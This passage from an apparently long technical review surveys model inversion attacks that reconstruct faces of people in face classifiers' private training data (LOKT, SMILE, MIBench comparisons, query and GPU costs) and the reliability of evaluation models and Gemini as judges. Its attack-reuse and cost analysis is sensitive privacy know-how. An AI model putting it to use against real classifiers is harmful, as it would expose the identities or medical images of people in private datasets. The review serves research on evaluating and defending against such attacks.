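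Nguyen and colleagues base their explanation on earlier research, which found that neural networks learn simple, general patterns before they memorise exceptions. Many of the generated images labelled as person 12 share the same facial features, while others look like various other people. The target tends to be more confident about the images with shared features. The surrogate fits those images first, because they reinforce the same pattern, and its confidence in them rises quickly. It seldom becomes confident about the others. The order in which the surrogate learns can therefore restore some of the information that the labels leave out.

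To test this, the researchers used a separate face recogniser to find the centre of each person's generated images, and counted the 70% nearest the centre as easy and the rest as hard. The target was generally more confident about the easy images. Over 200 rounds of training, a DenseNet-161 surrogate's confidence grew faster on the easy images, and many of them ended up with high scores. The researchers then took 500,000 generated images that the surrogate had not trained on and examined those it scored above 0.9. Most also scored high on the target, and few scored low. The result was similar with FFHQ as the public data.

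This supports the argument for images that come straight out of the generator. But an attack then spends hundreds of steps changing each image to maximize the surrogate's score, which is what produced the overfitted images in the LOMMA experiments. Comparing attacks on the surrogate with attacks on the target is therefore a more demanding test. The table shows attack accuracy in percent for FaceNet64, a CelebA classifier.

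| White-box attack | On the target itself | On $C$ | On DenseNet-161 | On three DenseNets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KEDMI | 81.1 | 42.1 | 65.1 | 69.0 |
| PLG-MI | 99.0 | 81.0 | 92.8 | 93.9 |

With the best surrogate, KEDMI loses 12 points and PLG-MI loses 5. The loss may come partly from the generator, since both attacks fit their generators to the target when they have white-box access. The surrogate produced as a by-product of training the GAN is much worse than the DenseNets, particularly for KEDMI.

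A surrogate that copies the target well for other purposes isn't necessarily good for inversion. The researchers also trained surrogates with DFMS-HL, a model stealing method that uses only labels. PLG-MI reached 67.1% accuracy with a DenseNet-161 surrogate trained this way, compared with 92.8% with LOKT's surrogate of the same architecture.

### Results across targets

The next table compares the attack accuracy, in percent, of LOKT and BREP-MI on eight combinations of target and data. The last column shows white-box PLG-MI for reference. PubFig83 is a set of photographs of 83 public figures, 50 of whom serve as private classes.

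| Private data | Public data | Target | BREP-MI | LOKT, $C$ | LOKT, DenseNet-161 | LOKT, three DenseNets | PLG-MI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | CelebA | FaceNet64 | 73.9 | 81.0 | 92.8 | 93.9 | 99.0 |
| CelebA | CelebA | ResNet-152 | 71.5 | 72.1 | 89.8 | 92.1 | 100.0 |
| CelebA | CelebA | VGG16 | 57.4 | 71.3 | 85.6 | 87.3 | 97.0 |
| CelebA | FFHQ | FaceNet64 | 43.0 | 43.3 | 59.1 | 62.1 | 95.0 |
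| FaceScrub | FaceScrub | FaceNet64 | 40.2 | 45.7 | 53.2 | 58.6 | 92.5 |
| FaceScrub | FFHQ | FaceNet64 | 37.3 | 44.5 | 47.2 | 53.7 | 89.1 |
| PubFig83 | PubFig83 | FaceNet64 | 55.6 | 74.8 | 61.6 | 80.0 | 99.6 |
| PubFig83 | FFHQ | FaceNet64 | 72.8 | 85.6 | 88.4 | 94.4 | 100.0 |

With three DenseNets, LOKT beats BREP-MI by 16 to 30 points in every setup tested. LOKT also won when it used BREP-MI's GAN architecture, so a better generator doesn't explain the lead. On the CelebA classifier with FFHQ, that change raised LOKT's accuracy from 62.1% to 72.3%. Crowd workers who compared the two attacks' images with real photographs preferred LOKT's in 64% of cases.

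The gap between LOKT and white-box PLG-MI varies much more. It is 5 to 10 points when both halves of the data come from CelebA, and 33 when FFHQ supplies the public faces. Distribution shift can't fully explain the larger gaps, since the gap is also 34 points when both halves come from FaceScrub. Nguyen and colleagues trained the FaceScrub GAN for a quarter as many rounds as the CelebA one, so its surrogates were trained on fewer labels, which may have widened the gap.

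LOKT also did better than BREP-MI on two classifiers trained to resist inversion. On the one defended with BiDO, LOKT reached 60.7% and BREP-MI 37.4%. With only labels and a good surrogate, LOKT beat KEDMI, an older white-box attack, which reached 42.8%. White-box PLG-MI still reached 87.5%.

### From a public teacher to a private student

LOKT builds its surrogate from scratch, but some targets are derived from a public model that anyone can download. In transfer learning, a developer creates a private model, the student, by taking a large public network, the teacher, keeping most of its layers unchanged and training only the last few on a small private dataset. *Model Inversion Attack against Transfer Learning* (Ye, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) inverts the public teacher and adapts the result to the private student.

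Their goal, unlike that of the other attacks, is to reconstruct one particular photograph from the student's output for it. In the paper's example, a small hospital builds its classifier on a public one, and an attacker who obtains the classifier's scores for a patient's X-ray tries to reconstruct the X-ray.

The attack removes the teacher's final layers, which leaves a feature extractor $T_E$. It then trains an inversion network $V$ on data similar to the teacher's training data to turn features back into images. Unlike the other attacks, it needs no search, because $V$ reconstructs an image in one pass.

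The student outputs scores instead of these features, so the attacker also needs a conversion network $I$ to translate between them. To train it, the attacker copies the teacher, gives the copy $A$ an output layer of the same size as the student's, and trains $A$ and $I$ together to minimise

$$\big\lVert I(A(x)) - T_E(x) \big\rVert^2$$

on the teacher's data and up to ten photographs per student class. The reconstruction of an unknown photograph $x$ is then $V(I(S(x)))$, where $S(x)$ is the student's output.

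This argument has a gap, because the loss never compares $A$'s output with the student's. Both outputs are lists of numbers of the same length, but nothing in the training makes the twelfth number, for example, mean the same thing in both, so it isn't obvious that $I$ can use the student's output.

A second version of the attack avoids this problem and doesn't need the teacher's data either. The attacker makes many variants of the few student photographs, some by adding noise and others by mixing in parts of other people's faces. The attacker uses the teacher to help choose changes that keep each variant's features close to those of the original. The attacker then uses the variants to train a shadow model with the same classes as the student, trains an inversion network on the shadow model, and applies that network to the student.

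Ye and colleagues tested the attack on FaceScrub, training the teacher on 426 people and the student on 100 others. They also tested it on handwritten digits, using a teacher trained on pictures of clothing. They report that the attack recovered recognisable images in both tests without querying the student.

The attacker instead needs the student's output for the photograph in question, the identity of the teacher, and several photographs of every person in the student's training data. In the example of person 12, an attacker who already has ten photographs of that person would learn little more from a reconstruction of the class. The attack is a greater threat when each image is itself secret, as with X-rays. It also allows the most direct reuse of the attacks here, since the same inverted teacher can serve for every student built on it, with only the conversion network having to be new.

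### Thousands of people and a few thousand queries

The classifiers in the LOKT experiments recognise between 50 and 1,000 people. In *From Head to Tail*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used SMILE, a black-box method, to attack downloadable face classifiers that recognise between 2,622 and 10,575 people.

The imbalance that hurt LOKT's simplest surrogate becomes extreme when a classifier recognises thousands of people. The researchers ran 20,000 generated faces through a ResNet-50 that recognises 8,631 people. About 66% of those people were never the top prediction, and only 9% were the top prediction for five or more faces. Doubling the number of faces mostly added faces for people who already had many. With a generator trained on the more varied FFHQ dataset, 54% of the people still had no faces.

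SMILE uses only 2,500 generated faces and gets more out of each one. It starts with a downloaded face recogniser trained on other data, keeps most of its layers fixed and gives it three new output branches. These learn to reproduce the target's full list of scores, and an extra loss term encourages them to disagree, so that each picks up something different. Training also gives more weight to images of rare people. The weight depends on how often the image's top-scoring person appears among the ten highest scores for all the faces:

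$$W = \frac{1 - 0.9}{1 - 0.9^{\,n+1}}$$

With $n = 1$ the weight is about 0.53, and for very common people it falls to 0.10.

Even so, the surrogates are poor classifiers. For the ResNet-50 target with FFHQ faces, one surrogate recognised 20% of real private photographs, up from 7% with ordinary training. SMILE therefore uses the surrogate only to find a starting image, by running MIRROR's white-box attack on it. A gradient-free search then improves the image with 1,000 queries to the target. This search keeps MIRROR's clipping but widens the allowed range from 1 to 1.7 standard deviations, so that it can correct the surrogate's mistakes.

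The table gives the accuracy, in percent, of attacks using an FFHQ generator. RLBMI is a 2023 attack that searches by reinforcement learning. SMILE's range covers two to six surrogate architectures.

| Target (private data) | MIRROR, black-box | RLBMI | SMILE | PPA, white-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 (VGGFace) | 59 | 67 | 73–81 | 100 |
| VGG16 with batch normalisation (VGGFace) | 61 | 61 | 56–75 | 98 |
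| ResNet-50 (VGGFace2) | 45 | 63 | 69–74 | 98 |
| InceptionV1 (VGGFace2) | 55 | 71 | 80–90 | 100 |
| InceptionV1 (CASIA) | 47 | 53 | 49–65 | 86 |
| SphereFace (CASIA) | 22 | 16 | 38–59 | 59 |

The attacks covered only 49 people per classifier, so each person accounts for about 2 percentage points of a score. RLBMI's scores are probably too high, because Li and colleagues found that the evaluation model accepted some badly distorted images that RLBMI produced.

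The choice of surrogate changes SMILE's accuracy by up to 20 points, and an attacker has no easy way to choose well. The surrogate's accuracy does not reliably predict how well the attack will work. Against the ResNet-50, an EfficientNet surrogate that recognised just 7% of private photographs led to slightly better reconstructions than one that recognised 20%. The data used to pretrain the surrogate seems to matter less. Against VGGFace targets, surrogates pretrained on CASIA did about as well as those pretrained on VGGFace2, even though VGGFace2's similarity to VGGFace might have given the latter an unfair advantage.

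SMILE is much weaker against defended classifiers. With the FFHQ generator, it reached 6% to 31% on eight classifiers that used various defences, while white-box PPA reached 57% to 100%.

These large classifiers are even harder to attack with labels alone. BREP-MI and LOKT can attack a person only if the target assigns at least one generated image to that person, and after 40,000 images more than half of the 8,631 people still had none. Li and colleagues suggest attacking the most exposed people instead, meaning those assigned the most generated faces. For these people, a surrogate trained on 2,500 labels gave attack accuracies of 16% to 39%. Who is most exposed depends partly on the generator. When a CelebA generator and an FFHQ generator each produced 2,500 faces, the two lists of the 300 most exposed people had 47 names in common, compared with about ten expected by chance.

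### What each new target costs

The number of queries matters most when the target is an online service, which may charge for each query and may notice thousands of similar faces. The table separates the queries each attack makes once per classifier from those it repeats for each person.

| Attack | Output used | Queries per classifier | Further queries per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| BREP-MI | Labels | – | About 60,000 |
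| LOKT, DenseNet surrogates | Labels | 12.66 million | 0 |
| MIRROR, black-box | Scores | 100,000 | 20,000 |
| RLBMI | Scores | 0 | 80,000 |
| SMILE | Scores | 2,500 | 1,000 |

The BREP-MI figure is an average, calculated from about 18 million queries for 300 people in a CelebA classifier, and includes the queries used to find the starting faces. LOKT used 12.66 million queries on the same classifier, 30% fewer, but the comparison depends on how many people are attacked. LOKT makes nearly all its queries while training the GAN, and the finished surrogates cover all 1,000 people without further queries. At BREP-MI's average, LOKT needs fewer queries only when the attacker targets more than about 210 people.

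Li and colleagues put the price of commercial face recognition at a tenth of a cent or more per query. At that rate, LOKT would cost at least $12,660 per classifier, and BREP-MI about $60 per person. SMILE would cost $3.50 for one person and $52.50 for 50. But SMILE has the advantage of using the classifier's scores, which the other two attacks don't, so the difference in cost doesn't mean that its search is hundreds of times better.

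For a new target, SMILE can reuse its downloaded generator, the pretrained recogniser and all its training settings, which were the same in every experiment. It still needs new scores for the 2,500 faces, a new surrogate and a new search for each person. LOKT can reuse its public photographs and its procedure, but its GAN and surrogates are tied to the target's list of people. If the new target recognises the same people, the old generator might still help, as PLG-MI's did across architectures. Nguyen and colleagues trained a new one for each target, so their experiments don't test this.

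## MIBench: twelve attacks compared at two image resolutions, and what they cost

Most of the attack accuracies so far come from the attacks' developers, who chose the targets, the image size and the competitors' settings. For example, PLG-MI's developers used images 64 pixels wide and PPA's used images 224 pixels wide, so their results don't show which attack would do better on the same classifier.

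Qiu and colleagues posted the MIBench benchmark in October 2024 and revised it in March 2025. They rebuilt twelve attacks and seven defences in one code base, with shared targets and shared public data. Zhou and colleagues write that this removes much of the variation that otherwise makes published numbers incomparable. (Yixiang Qiu, the first author, also led the work on IF-GMI, one of the twelve.)

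### The main comparison

The private data is always FaceScrub, the public data is FFHQ, and every attack produces five images per person. The low-resolution target is IR-152, a ResNet-152 variant that takes 64-pixel images. The high-resolution target is an ordinary ResNet-152 that takes 224-pixel images.

The table gives attack accuracy in percent and the FID, for which lower is better. C2FMI is a black-box attack from 2023 that uses a second network to estimate a starting latent vector, then improves that vector with a genetic algorithm. VMI and RLBMI are missing because they were too slow.

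| Attack | Accuracy, 64 pixels | Accuracy, 224 pixels | FID, 64 pixels | FID, 224 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GMI | 15.3 | 7.3 | 91.9 | 119.8 |
| KEDMI | 40.4 | 25.2 | 61.0 | 124.5 |
| MIRROR, white-box | 31.1 | 34.8 | 36.6 | 59.6 |
| PPA | 84.4 | 91.3 | 31.4 | 46.2 |
| PLG-MI | 99.8 | 92.6 | 74.2 | 117.9 |
| LOMMA with GMI | 55.7 | 73.5 | 62.1 | 111.2 |
| LOMMA with KEDMI | 71.1 | 62.7 | 62.5 | 103.5 |
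| IF-GMI | 79.7 | 81.5 | 33.1 | 47.6 |
| MIRROR, black-box | 52.6 | 61.1 | 54.2 | 92.4 |
| C2FMI | 26.3 | 41.4 | 43.5 | 47.3 |
| BREP-MI | 35.4 | 34.2 | 74.5 | 105.5 |
| LOKT | 83.4 | 32.8 | 71.7 | 127.7 |

PLG-MI and PPA come first and second in both settings, and GMI comes last. The rank correlation between the two accuracy columns is 0.71, where 1 would mean an identical order. Most of the disagreement comes from LOKT, which falls from third place to tenth. Without LOKT the correlation is 0.90.

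A poor generator may have hurt LOKT in two ways, because the generated images both train its surrogate and serve as its reconstructions. At 224 pixels, LOKT had the worst FID of all the attacks. BREP-MI's images also became less realistic, but its accuracy hardly changed, possibly because it searches with labels from the target itself. LOKT's low-resolution result is also surprising, because it is 30 points higher than the 53.7% its developers reported with the same two datasets and a different target. BREP-MI's results in the two papers are within 2 points of each other.

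PLG-MI stayed accurate at 224 pixels, but its FID rose to 117.9, compared with 46.2 for PPA. Qiu and colleagues attribute such gaps to the generators, since the attacks with low FIDs use some version of StyleGAN. They also showed 160 people five real photographs of a person and asked them to pick the three reconstructions that looked most similar. People picked 56% of PPA's images and 33% of PLG-MI's, although the two attacks scored almost equally on the evaluation model.

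MIRROR's black-box version is an even clearer case. It beat the white-box version by more than 20 points in both settings despite having less access, but participants picked only 3% of its images, compared with 49% for the white-box version. The researchers traced the problem to the genetic algorithm, which probably pushes StyleGAN's $w$ vectors to values that the generator can't turn into normal faces. When the algorithm searched over $z$ instead, the images looked normal.

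### Separating the target from the resolution

These results can't isolate the effect of resolution, because the target classifier changes too. The low-resolution target classifies 98.2% of unseen photographs correctly, and the high-resolution one 92.2%. The evaluation model also changes, from a ResNet-50 to an Inception-v3, and attacks with their own GANs need larger ones for the larger images.

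The supplement contains a better test of transfer that keeps the resolution fixed and changes only the target. The next table gives attack accuracy in percent for the white-box attacks. MaxViT combines convolutions with the attention layers of a vision transformer.

| Attack | IR-152, 64 pixels | VGG16, 64 pixels | ResNet-152, 224 pixels | ResNeSt-101, 224 pixels | MaxViT, 224 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
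| GMI | 15.3 | 1.3 | 7.3 | 6.9 | 1.8 |
| KEDMI | 40.4 | 7.4 | 25.2 | 15.3 | 11.2 |
| MIRROR | 31.1 | 6.1 | 34.8 | 38.0 | 14.6 |
| PPA | 84.4 | 26.3 | 91.3 | 90.4 | 52.2 |
| PLG-MI | 99.8 | 46.5 | 92.6 | 93.1 | 32.2 |
| LOMMA with GMI | 55.7 | 9.1 | 73.5 | 57.7 | 37.4 |
| LOMMA with KEDMI | 71.1 | 23.3 | 62.7 | 37.3 | 29.4 |
| IF-GMI | 79.7 | 20.8 | 81.5 | 73.6 | 40.8 |
| *Target's test accuracy* | 98.2 | 87.8 | 92.2 | 93.2 | 94.6 |

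PPA drops 58 points and PLG-MI drops 53 when the target classifier changes from IR-152 to VGG16, far more than either dropped in the main comparison. But the attacks rank in almost the same order. An attacker could use the IR-152 results to choose an attack for the VGG16, though not to predict how well it would work.

The ranking of the attacks also changes on MaxViT, where PLG-MI drops from first place to fourth, behind PPA, IF-GMI and LOMMA with GMI. PPA's accuracy varied by only 6 points across the 13 convolutional FaceScrub classifiers that Struppek and colleagues attacked, but in MIBench it is 39 points lower on MaxViT than on ResNet-152. One network isn't enough to tell whether transformers in general resist these attacks or whether the attacks' settings, developed on convolutional networks, don't suit MaxViT.

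Changing the data reorders the attacks again. Against a ResNet-152 trained on CelebA, with FFHQ as public data, IF-GMI reached 98.6%, PLG-MI 95.3% and PPA 93.6%. When MetFaces replaced FFHQ, IF-GMI reached 93.4%, but PPA fell to 46.3% and PLG-MI to 12.6%. On Stanford Dogs, with AFHQ Dogs as public data, IF-GMI and PPA were above 90%, while PLG-MI reached 21.6%. PLG-MI has to train its own GAN on the public data, which is small here: MetFaces has only 1,336 images and AFHQ Dogs about 4,700. PLG-MI's FIDs of 394 and 238 suggest that those GANs hardly worked. PPA and IF-GMI can use a StyleGAN2 that others have trained successfully on the same small dataset.

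### How much tuning the comparison needed

PPA's stable second place also depended on retuning. In a separate low-resolution test, Qiu and colleagues ran it from 20 starting vectors per person. With 50 search steps, the published setting for FaceScrub and FFHQ, attack accuracy was 43.3%, which would have placed PPA seventh instead of second. With 600 steps it was 84.4%, the same as in the main comparison, which therefore presumably also used 600.

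The choice of loss matters too. Against the high-resolution ResNet-152, PPA reached 76.9% with cross-entropy, 81.2% with the max-margin loss, 88.6% with a version of LOMMA's loss and 91.3% with its usual Poincaré loss. The researchers then distilled three extra networks from the target, as LOMMA does, and attacked them all together. With this change, all four losses reached between 90.1% and 94.6%, and cross-entropy did slightly better than the others. An attacker who can't tell which loss suits a new target could therefore distil extra networks instead, although this takes more computation.

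### Do more accurate classifiers leak more?

Zhang, Jia and colleagues found that GMI recovered more from classifiers that were more accurate. To see whether newer attacks behave the same way, Qiu and colleagues attacked several low-resolution versions of ResNet-152 with different test accuracies. Most attacks did better against the more accurate versions. Success rose fairly steadily with accuracy for PPA and PLG-MI, and more erratically for GMI and KEDMI. Qiu and colleagues conclude that leakage is strongly correlated with test accuracy, and that current defences can't reduce leakage without making the classifier worse.

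This is a reasonable rule for networks trained in the same way, but it doesn't hold across training methods or architectures. MaxViT is the most accurate of the three high-resolution targets in the table above and the hardest to attack. Another MIBench test gives a stronger counterexample. It compared an undefended network, whose training was stopped early so that it classified 86.1% of unseen photographs correctly, with a network trained with negative label smoothing, which classified 86.9% correctly. PPA's attack accuracy was 82.6% on the first and 32.0% on the second.

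Smith and colleagues found a similar exception with Mixup. Their Mixup-trained ResNet-152 had a higher test accuracy on FaceScrub than the ordinary one (97.1% compared with 94.3%), but PPA with its published settings scored 48.8% against it and 82.3% against the ordinary network. The same happened on CelebA. Zhang, Lan and colleagues' rescaling experiment lowered attack accuracy without changing test accuracy. A classifier's test accuracy is therefore a weak predictor of how well a fixed attack will transfer to it.

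### What a new target costs

An attacker who plans to attack $N$ classifiers can write the total cost as

$$C = C_{\text{prior}} + \sum_{t=1}^{N}\big(A_t + K_t\, s_t\big)$$

$C_{\text{prior}}$ is the compute needed to train a generator before any target is involved, which is close to zero if the attacker downloads one. $A_t$ is the compute needed to adapt the attack to target $t$, $K_t$ is the number of classes the attacker wants from that target, and $s_t$ is the compute per class. An attacker who reuses a prior incurs $C_{\text{prior}}$ only once, and reusing settings keeps tuning out of $A_t$.

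| Attack | Once | For each target | For each class |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPA, MIRROR, IF-GMI | Download or train a generator | Score random faces | Search |
| GMI without the diversity term | Train a GAN | Nothing | Search |
| VMI | Download or train a generator | Nothing | Fit a distribution |
| PPDG-MI | Download or train a generator | Score random faces | Search, retrain the generator, search again |
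| KEDMI, PLG-MI | Collect public images | Score the images and train a GAN | Search |
| LOKT | Collect public images | Train a GAN and surrogates on the target's labels | Search on a surrogate |

LOMMA increases $A_t$ by distilling extra networks, and it also makes each search slower. PPA's $A_t$ is tiny compared with its search. Scoring the random faces takes 4,000 runs of the classifier, while the search takes 5.3 million (200 images through 50 steps for each of 530 people).

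### A worked example

Struppek and colleagues timed PPA and VMI with the same 256-pixel StyleGAN2 on a single V100 GPU. PPA took about 5 minutes to optimise 200 images. Fitting VMI to one class took about 35 minutes with Gaussian distributions and 2 hours with flows. If PPA optimises one batch of 200 images per class, and we ignore the small $A_t$, attacking a classifier of 530 people takes $530 \times 5 / 60 \approx 44$ hours. The last column shows this time multiplied by 13, the number of FaceScrub classifiers in the PPA experiments.

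| Attack | Per class | One target | 13 targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPA | 5 minutes | 44 hours | 574 hours |
| VMI, Gaussian | 35 minutes | 309 hours | 4,019 hours |
| VMI, flows | 2 hours | 1,060 hours | 13,780 hours |

On one GPU, attacking all 13 classifiers would take 24 days (574 hours) with PPA, about five and a half months with the Gaussian version of VMI and more than a year and a half with the flow version. Both attacks can reuse their generator across classifiers, so the difference comes entirely from the time per target, $s_t$. An attacker targeting one person would wait 5 minutes with PPA or 35 with Gaussian VMI, and might not mind the difference. The actual attacks on the 13 classifiers probably took longer than 574 hours, because they used a StyleGAN2 that produces 1,024-pixel images.

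PPA's total of 574 hours for 13 targets does not include training the generator. Struppek and colleagues trained the 256-pixel StyleGAN2 on four GPUs, showing it 25 million images, counting repeats. According to a table of training times in a guide by Paperspace, a cloud computing company, this takes 1 day and 20 hours on four GPUs, or 6 days and 21 hours on one. Adding the single-GPU figure of 165 hours would raise PPA's total to 739 hours. An attack that had to train a generator of this size for each of the 13 targets would need 2,145 hours for training alone. KEDMI and PLG-MI use smaller GANs, so they should need less time than that.

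### The benchmark's own timings

Qiu and colleagues measured how long each attack takes for a single class. The last column uses their figures to estimate how long it would take to attack all 530 people in FaceScrub one after another.

| Attack | Seconds per class | Hours for 530 classes |
|---|---|---|
| MIRROR, white-box | 43 | 6 |
| PLG-MI | 59 | 9 |
| KEDMI | 73 | 11 |
| GMI | 78 | 11 |
| IF-GMI | 83 | 12 |
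| C2FMI | 83 | 12 |
| PPA | 124 | 18 |
| LOMMA with KEDMI | 127 | 19 |
| LOMMA with GMI | 133 | 20 |
| MIRROR, black-box | 161 | 24 |
| LOKT | 219 | 32 |
| BREP-MI | 298 | 44 |
| VMI | 5,910 | 870 |
| RLBMI | 10,633 | 1,565 |

Attacking one FaceScrub classifier would take 36 days with VMI and 65 days with RLBMI. Qiu and colleagues therefore left both out of the main comparison and tested them only on 100 people from CelebA at low resolution, using other CelebA images as public data. RLBMI reached 78.0% and VMI reached 16.8%. VMI's developers had reported 58% for their best version on a CelebA classifier, so the benchmark's version may have been poorly tuned.

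The timings for KEDMI, PLG-MI and LOKT seem to cover only $s_t$, since training a GAN takes longer than a minute or two. PLG-MI is 65 seconds per class faster than PPA, which adds up to 9.6 hours over 530 people. It takes less time overall only if labelling the public images and training its GAN take less than 9.6 hours for each target classifier. For a handful of people, PPA would almost certainly be faster overall.

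Ratios between attacks are more reliable than absolute times. LOMMA makes KEDMI 1.74 times slower in MIBench and 1.71 times slower in the tests by LOMMA's developers, but KEDMI alone took about 73 seconds per person in MIBench and about 4 in the developers' tests. Times in other reports differ even more. *An Automated, Scalable Machine Learning Model Inversion Assessment Pipeline* (2025) ran GMI against a VGG16 that recognises the ten classes of STL-10, a set of photographs of animals and vehicles. This took about 12 hours with the lightest settings and 48 hours, or almost 5 hours per class, with 10,000 iterations.

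Estimates of the time needed to retrain a generator differ just as widely. PPDG-MI's developers reported about two minutes per person in one test. *Don't Trust the AI Ecosystem* (2026) reports 49 hours for a single batch on CelebA with the same attack and attributes this to the repeated retraining. That paper proposes a faster competing attack, which hides training data in the model during training, so its researchers had little reason to make PPDG-MI run quickly.

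Judging the images costs much less than making them. Ho and colleagues estimate that a commercial multimodal model could judge 71,880 reconstructions for about $20.75.

The computing time these attacks need has also limited the evidence about transfer. Struppek and colleagues compared PPA with the older attacks on only one target, partly because VMI and KEDMI took so long, and used their remaining computing time for PPA. Smith and colleagues attacked 100 people in each of 156 combinations of target and attack settings. At 5 minutes per person, this would take 1,300 hours on a V100. Including everyone in FaceScrub and the 1,000 people from CelebA would raise the total to almost 10,000 hours.

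## Whether an evaluation model can tell a real reconstruction from a misleading one

MIBench runs all its attacks on the same targets and data, but it still scores them mainly with an evaluation model. This model is a second classifier of the same people, so attack accuracy measures whether one classifier recognises images reconstructed from another. If the evaluation model makes the same mistake as the target classifier, an image counts as a success even if nobody who knows the person it is meant to show would recognise them in it.

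Evaluation models classify real photographs very accurately. The Inception-v3 networks that Peng and colleagues use correctly classify 96.5% of unseen FaceScrub photographs and 94.9% of unseen CelebA photographs. But all of those photographs show someone the model was trained to recognise, and a reconstruction may not. An evaluation model has no output for "none of these", so it assigns every reconstruction to whichever person fits best, out of 530 for FaceScrub. A face with roughly the right hair, age and jaw may therefore be enough to count as a match.

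### How one image can fool two networks

Ho and colleagues have examined this problem in the most detail. They posted a first version of their study in 2025 (*Uncovering the Limitations of Model Inversion Evaluation*), in which people judged the reconstructions. In the later version, which appeared in the Findings of the computer vision conference CVPR in 2026, a multimodal language model does most of the judging. (A multimodal model accepts images as well as text.)

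They argue that misleading reconstructions are Type I adversarial examples. In the more familiar Type II attack, somebody changes a photograph too slightly for a person to notice, and the classifier's answer changes. A Type I attack changes the photograph so much that it shows someone else, and the classifier's answer stays the same. The name comes from statistics, where a Type I error is a false positive. If $x$ is a real photograph of person $c$, $x'$ is the altered image and $O$ is an ideal observer who always sees who is in a picture, then

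$$T(x') = T(x) = c \quad \text{but} \quad O(x') \neq O(x)$$

To make an adversarial example, an attacker keeps the classifier fixed and changes the input to get a high score for class $c$. An inversion attack does the same thing, and its loss has no term for how the image looks to an observer. Adversarial examples also tend to transfer between networks, especially those trained for the same task. The target and the evaluation model learn to recognise the same people from the same photographs, so an image that fools the target has a good chance of fooling the evaluation model too.

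(The match with the definition is a little loose. A Type I attack starts from a real photograph of the person, and an inversion attack starts from a stranger's face. The finished image still meets the condition above, and only the finished image gets a score.)

Ho and colleagues tested the argument with a control experiment. They took PPA reconstructions, made from a FaceScrub ResNet-18, that people had judged to show someone other than the attacked person. The evaluation model assigned 89.04% of these failures to the attacked person, compared with only 0.94% of unrelated natural photographs. In similar tests on CelebA, the evaluation model assigned between 41% and 94% of failed reconstructions to the attacked person, depending on the attack and the target, and none of the natural photographs.

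So the evaluation model doesn't accept just any face as person 12, and the optimisation must put something into the images that it responds to. The experiment doesn't show whether this is an adversarial pattern or a resemblance, because most unrelated photographs look nothing like person 12, while a failed reconstruction may have the right age, hair and face shape and still be the wrong person. Photographs of lookalikes would have made a fairer comparison. A near miss and an adversarial pattern are both false positives, but only the near miss reveals something about the person.

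### Gemini as the judge

The replacement test gives a general-purpose model one reconstruction and four real photographs of the attacked person. The model is prompted to answer only yes or no to whether they show the same person, allowing for ageing, lighting, hairstyle and glasses. The share of yes answers replaces attack accuracy. The test uses a general-purpose model because one trained on other data for other tasks shouldn't share the target classifier's mistakes.

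To choose a judge, Ho and colleagues ran the test on pairs of real FaceScrub photographs, where the right answer is known. The table gives percentages.

| Model | Yes, same person | Yes, different person | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 | 93.8 | 4.4 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 88.5 | 5.5 | 0 |
| ChatGPT-5 | 17.5 | 0.1 | 77–80 |
| ChatGPT-5, prompt without identity words | 95.2 | 5.6 | 1–2 |

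Gemini 2.0, the chosen evaluation model, accepted 94.9% of matching pairs and 8.3% of mismatched ones on CelebA. It also worked for dog breeds, accepting 90.1% of matching pairs and 1.3% of mismatched ones.

Gemini's answers are fairly stable. It answered yes for 28.4% of PPA's reconstructions from the ResNet-18, and its successor, Gemini 2.5, did so for 29.1%. Choosing different reference photographs changed the result by less than half a percentage point. Rewording the question mattered more, with a standard deviation of 3.2 points across three versions. Consistent answers can still be wrong, so these results don't show whether 28% is correct.

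### Six classifiers, two rankings

Ho and colleagues applied both measures to reconstructions that PPA made from six FaceScrub classifiers using an FFHQ generator. MobileNet-V2 is a small network designed for phones. The last two columns show how often the evaluation model accepted the images Gemini had accepted and the images Gemini had rejected. All figures are percentages.

| Target classifier | Attack accuracy | Gemini says yes | Accepted, if Gemini says yes | Accepted, if Gemini says no |
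|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 91.39 | 28.37 | 94.68 | 90.09 |
| ResNet-152 | 86.84 | 30.26 | 90.88 | 85.09 |
| ResNet-101 | 84.69 | 28.68 | 89.64 | 82.71 |
| MobileNet-V2 | 83.37 | 47.18 | 86.70 | 80.39 |
| MaxViT | 79.48 | 30.19 | 84.84 | 77.16 |
| DenseNet-121 | 72.41 | 27.43 | 78.42 | 70.13 |

The ranking changes almost completely. ResNet-18 falls from first place to fifth, and MobileNet-V2 rises from fourth to first. The rank correlation between the two measures is 0.14, where 0 would mean no relation.

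Attack accuracy is a weighted average of the last two columns. If $p$ is the share of images that Gemini accepts, and TPR and FPR are the true- and false-positive rates in those columns, then for MobileNet-V2

$$p \cdot \mathrm{TPR} + (1-p) \cdot \mathrm{FPR} = 0.4718 \times 86.70 + 0.5282 \times 80.39 = 40.90 + 42.46 \approx 83.37$$

By Gemini's verdict, then, just over half of this target's "successes" are failures. For the ResNet-18 it is 71%.

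The evaluation model's verdict on a single image gives almost no information about Gemini's. Gemini accepts 47.2% of all MobileNet-V2 reconstructions and 49.1% of those that the evaluation model accepted. For ResNet-18, the rates are 28.4% and 29.4%.

The two nearly equal rates could be the fault of either the evaluation model or Gemini, because a judge that answered at random would also produce them. The most alarming figure in the study is the 99% false-positive rate for PLG-MI, which arose because the evaluation model accepted nearly every image from that attack, including the failures. Gemini still accepted 74% of PLG-MI's images in that test.

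Excluding MobileNet-V2, the five targets are within 3 points of each other under Gemini, compared with 19 points under attack accuracy. The study averaged about 2,800 images per set-up, so each percentage has a standard error of almost one point even if all the images are independent. I would not draw conclusions from Gemini's ordering of those five.

The older attacks on CelebA show a more regular reversal. Ho and colleagues re-scored KEDMI and LOMMA against three low-resolution targets (VGG16, IR-152 and FaceNet64, a version of face.evoLVe). The table gives attack accuracy followed by Gemini's yes rate, both in percent.

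| Attack | Public data | VGG16 | IR-152 | FaceNet64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LOMMA | CelebA | 90.1 / 79.9 | 90.4 / 79.8 | 92.0 / 78.7 |
| LOMMA | FFHQ | 63.1 / 55.3 | 77.7 / 44.9 | 72.1 / 46.3 |
| KEDMI | CelebA | 73.1 / 69.5 | 79.3 / 66.7 | 80.5 / 65.7 |
| KEDMI | FFHQ | 42.5 / 38.1 | 52.2 / 37.7 | 54.6 / 36.1 |

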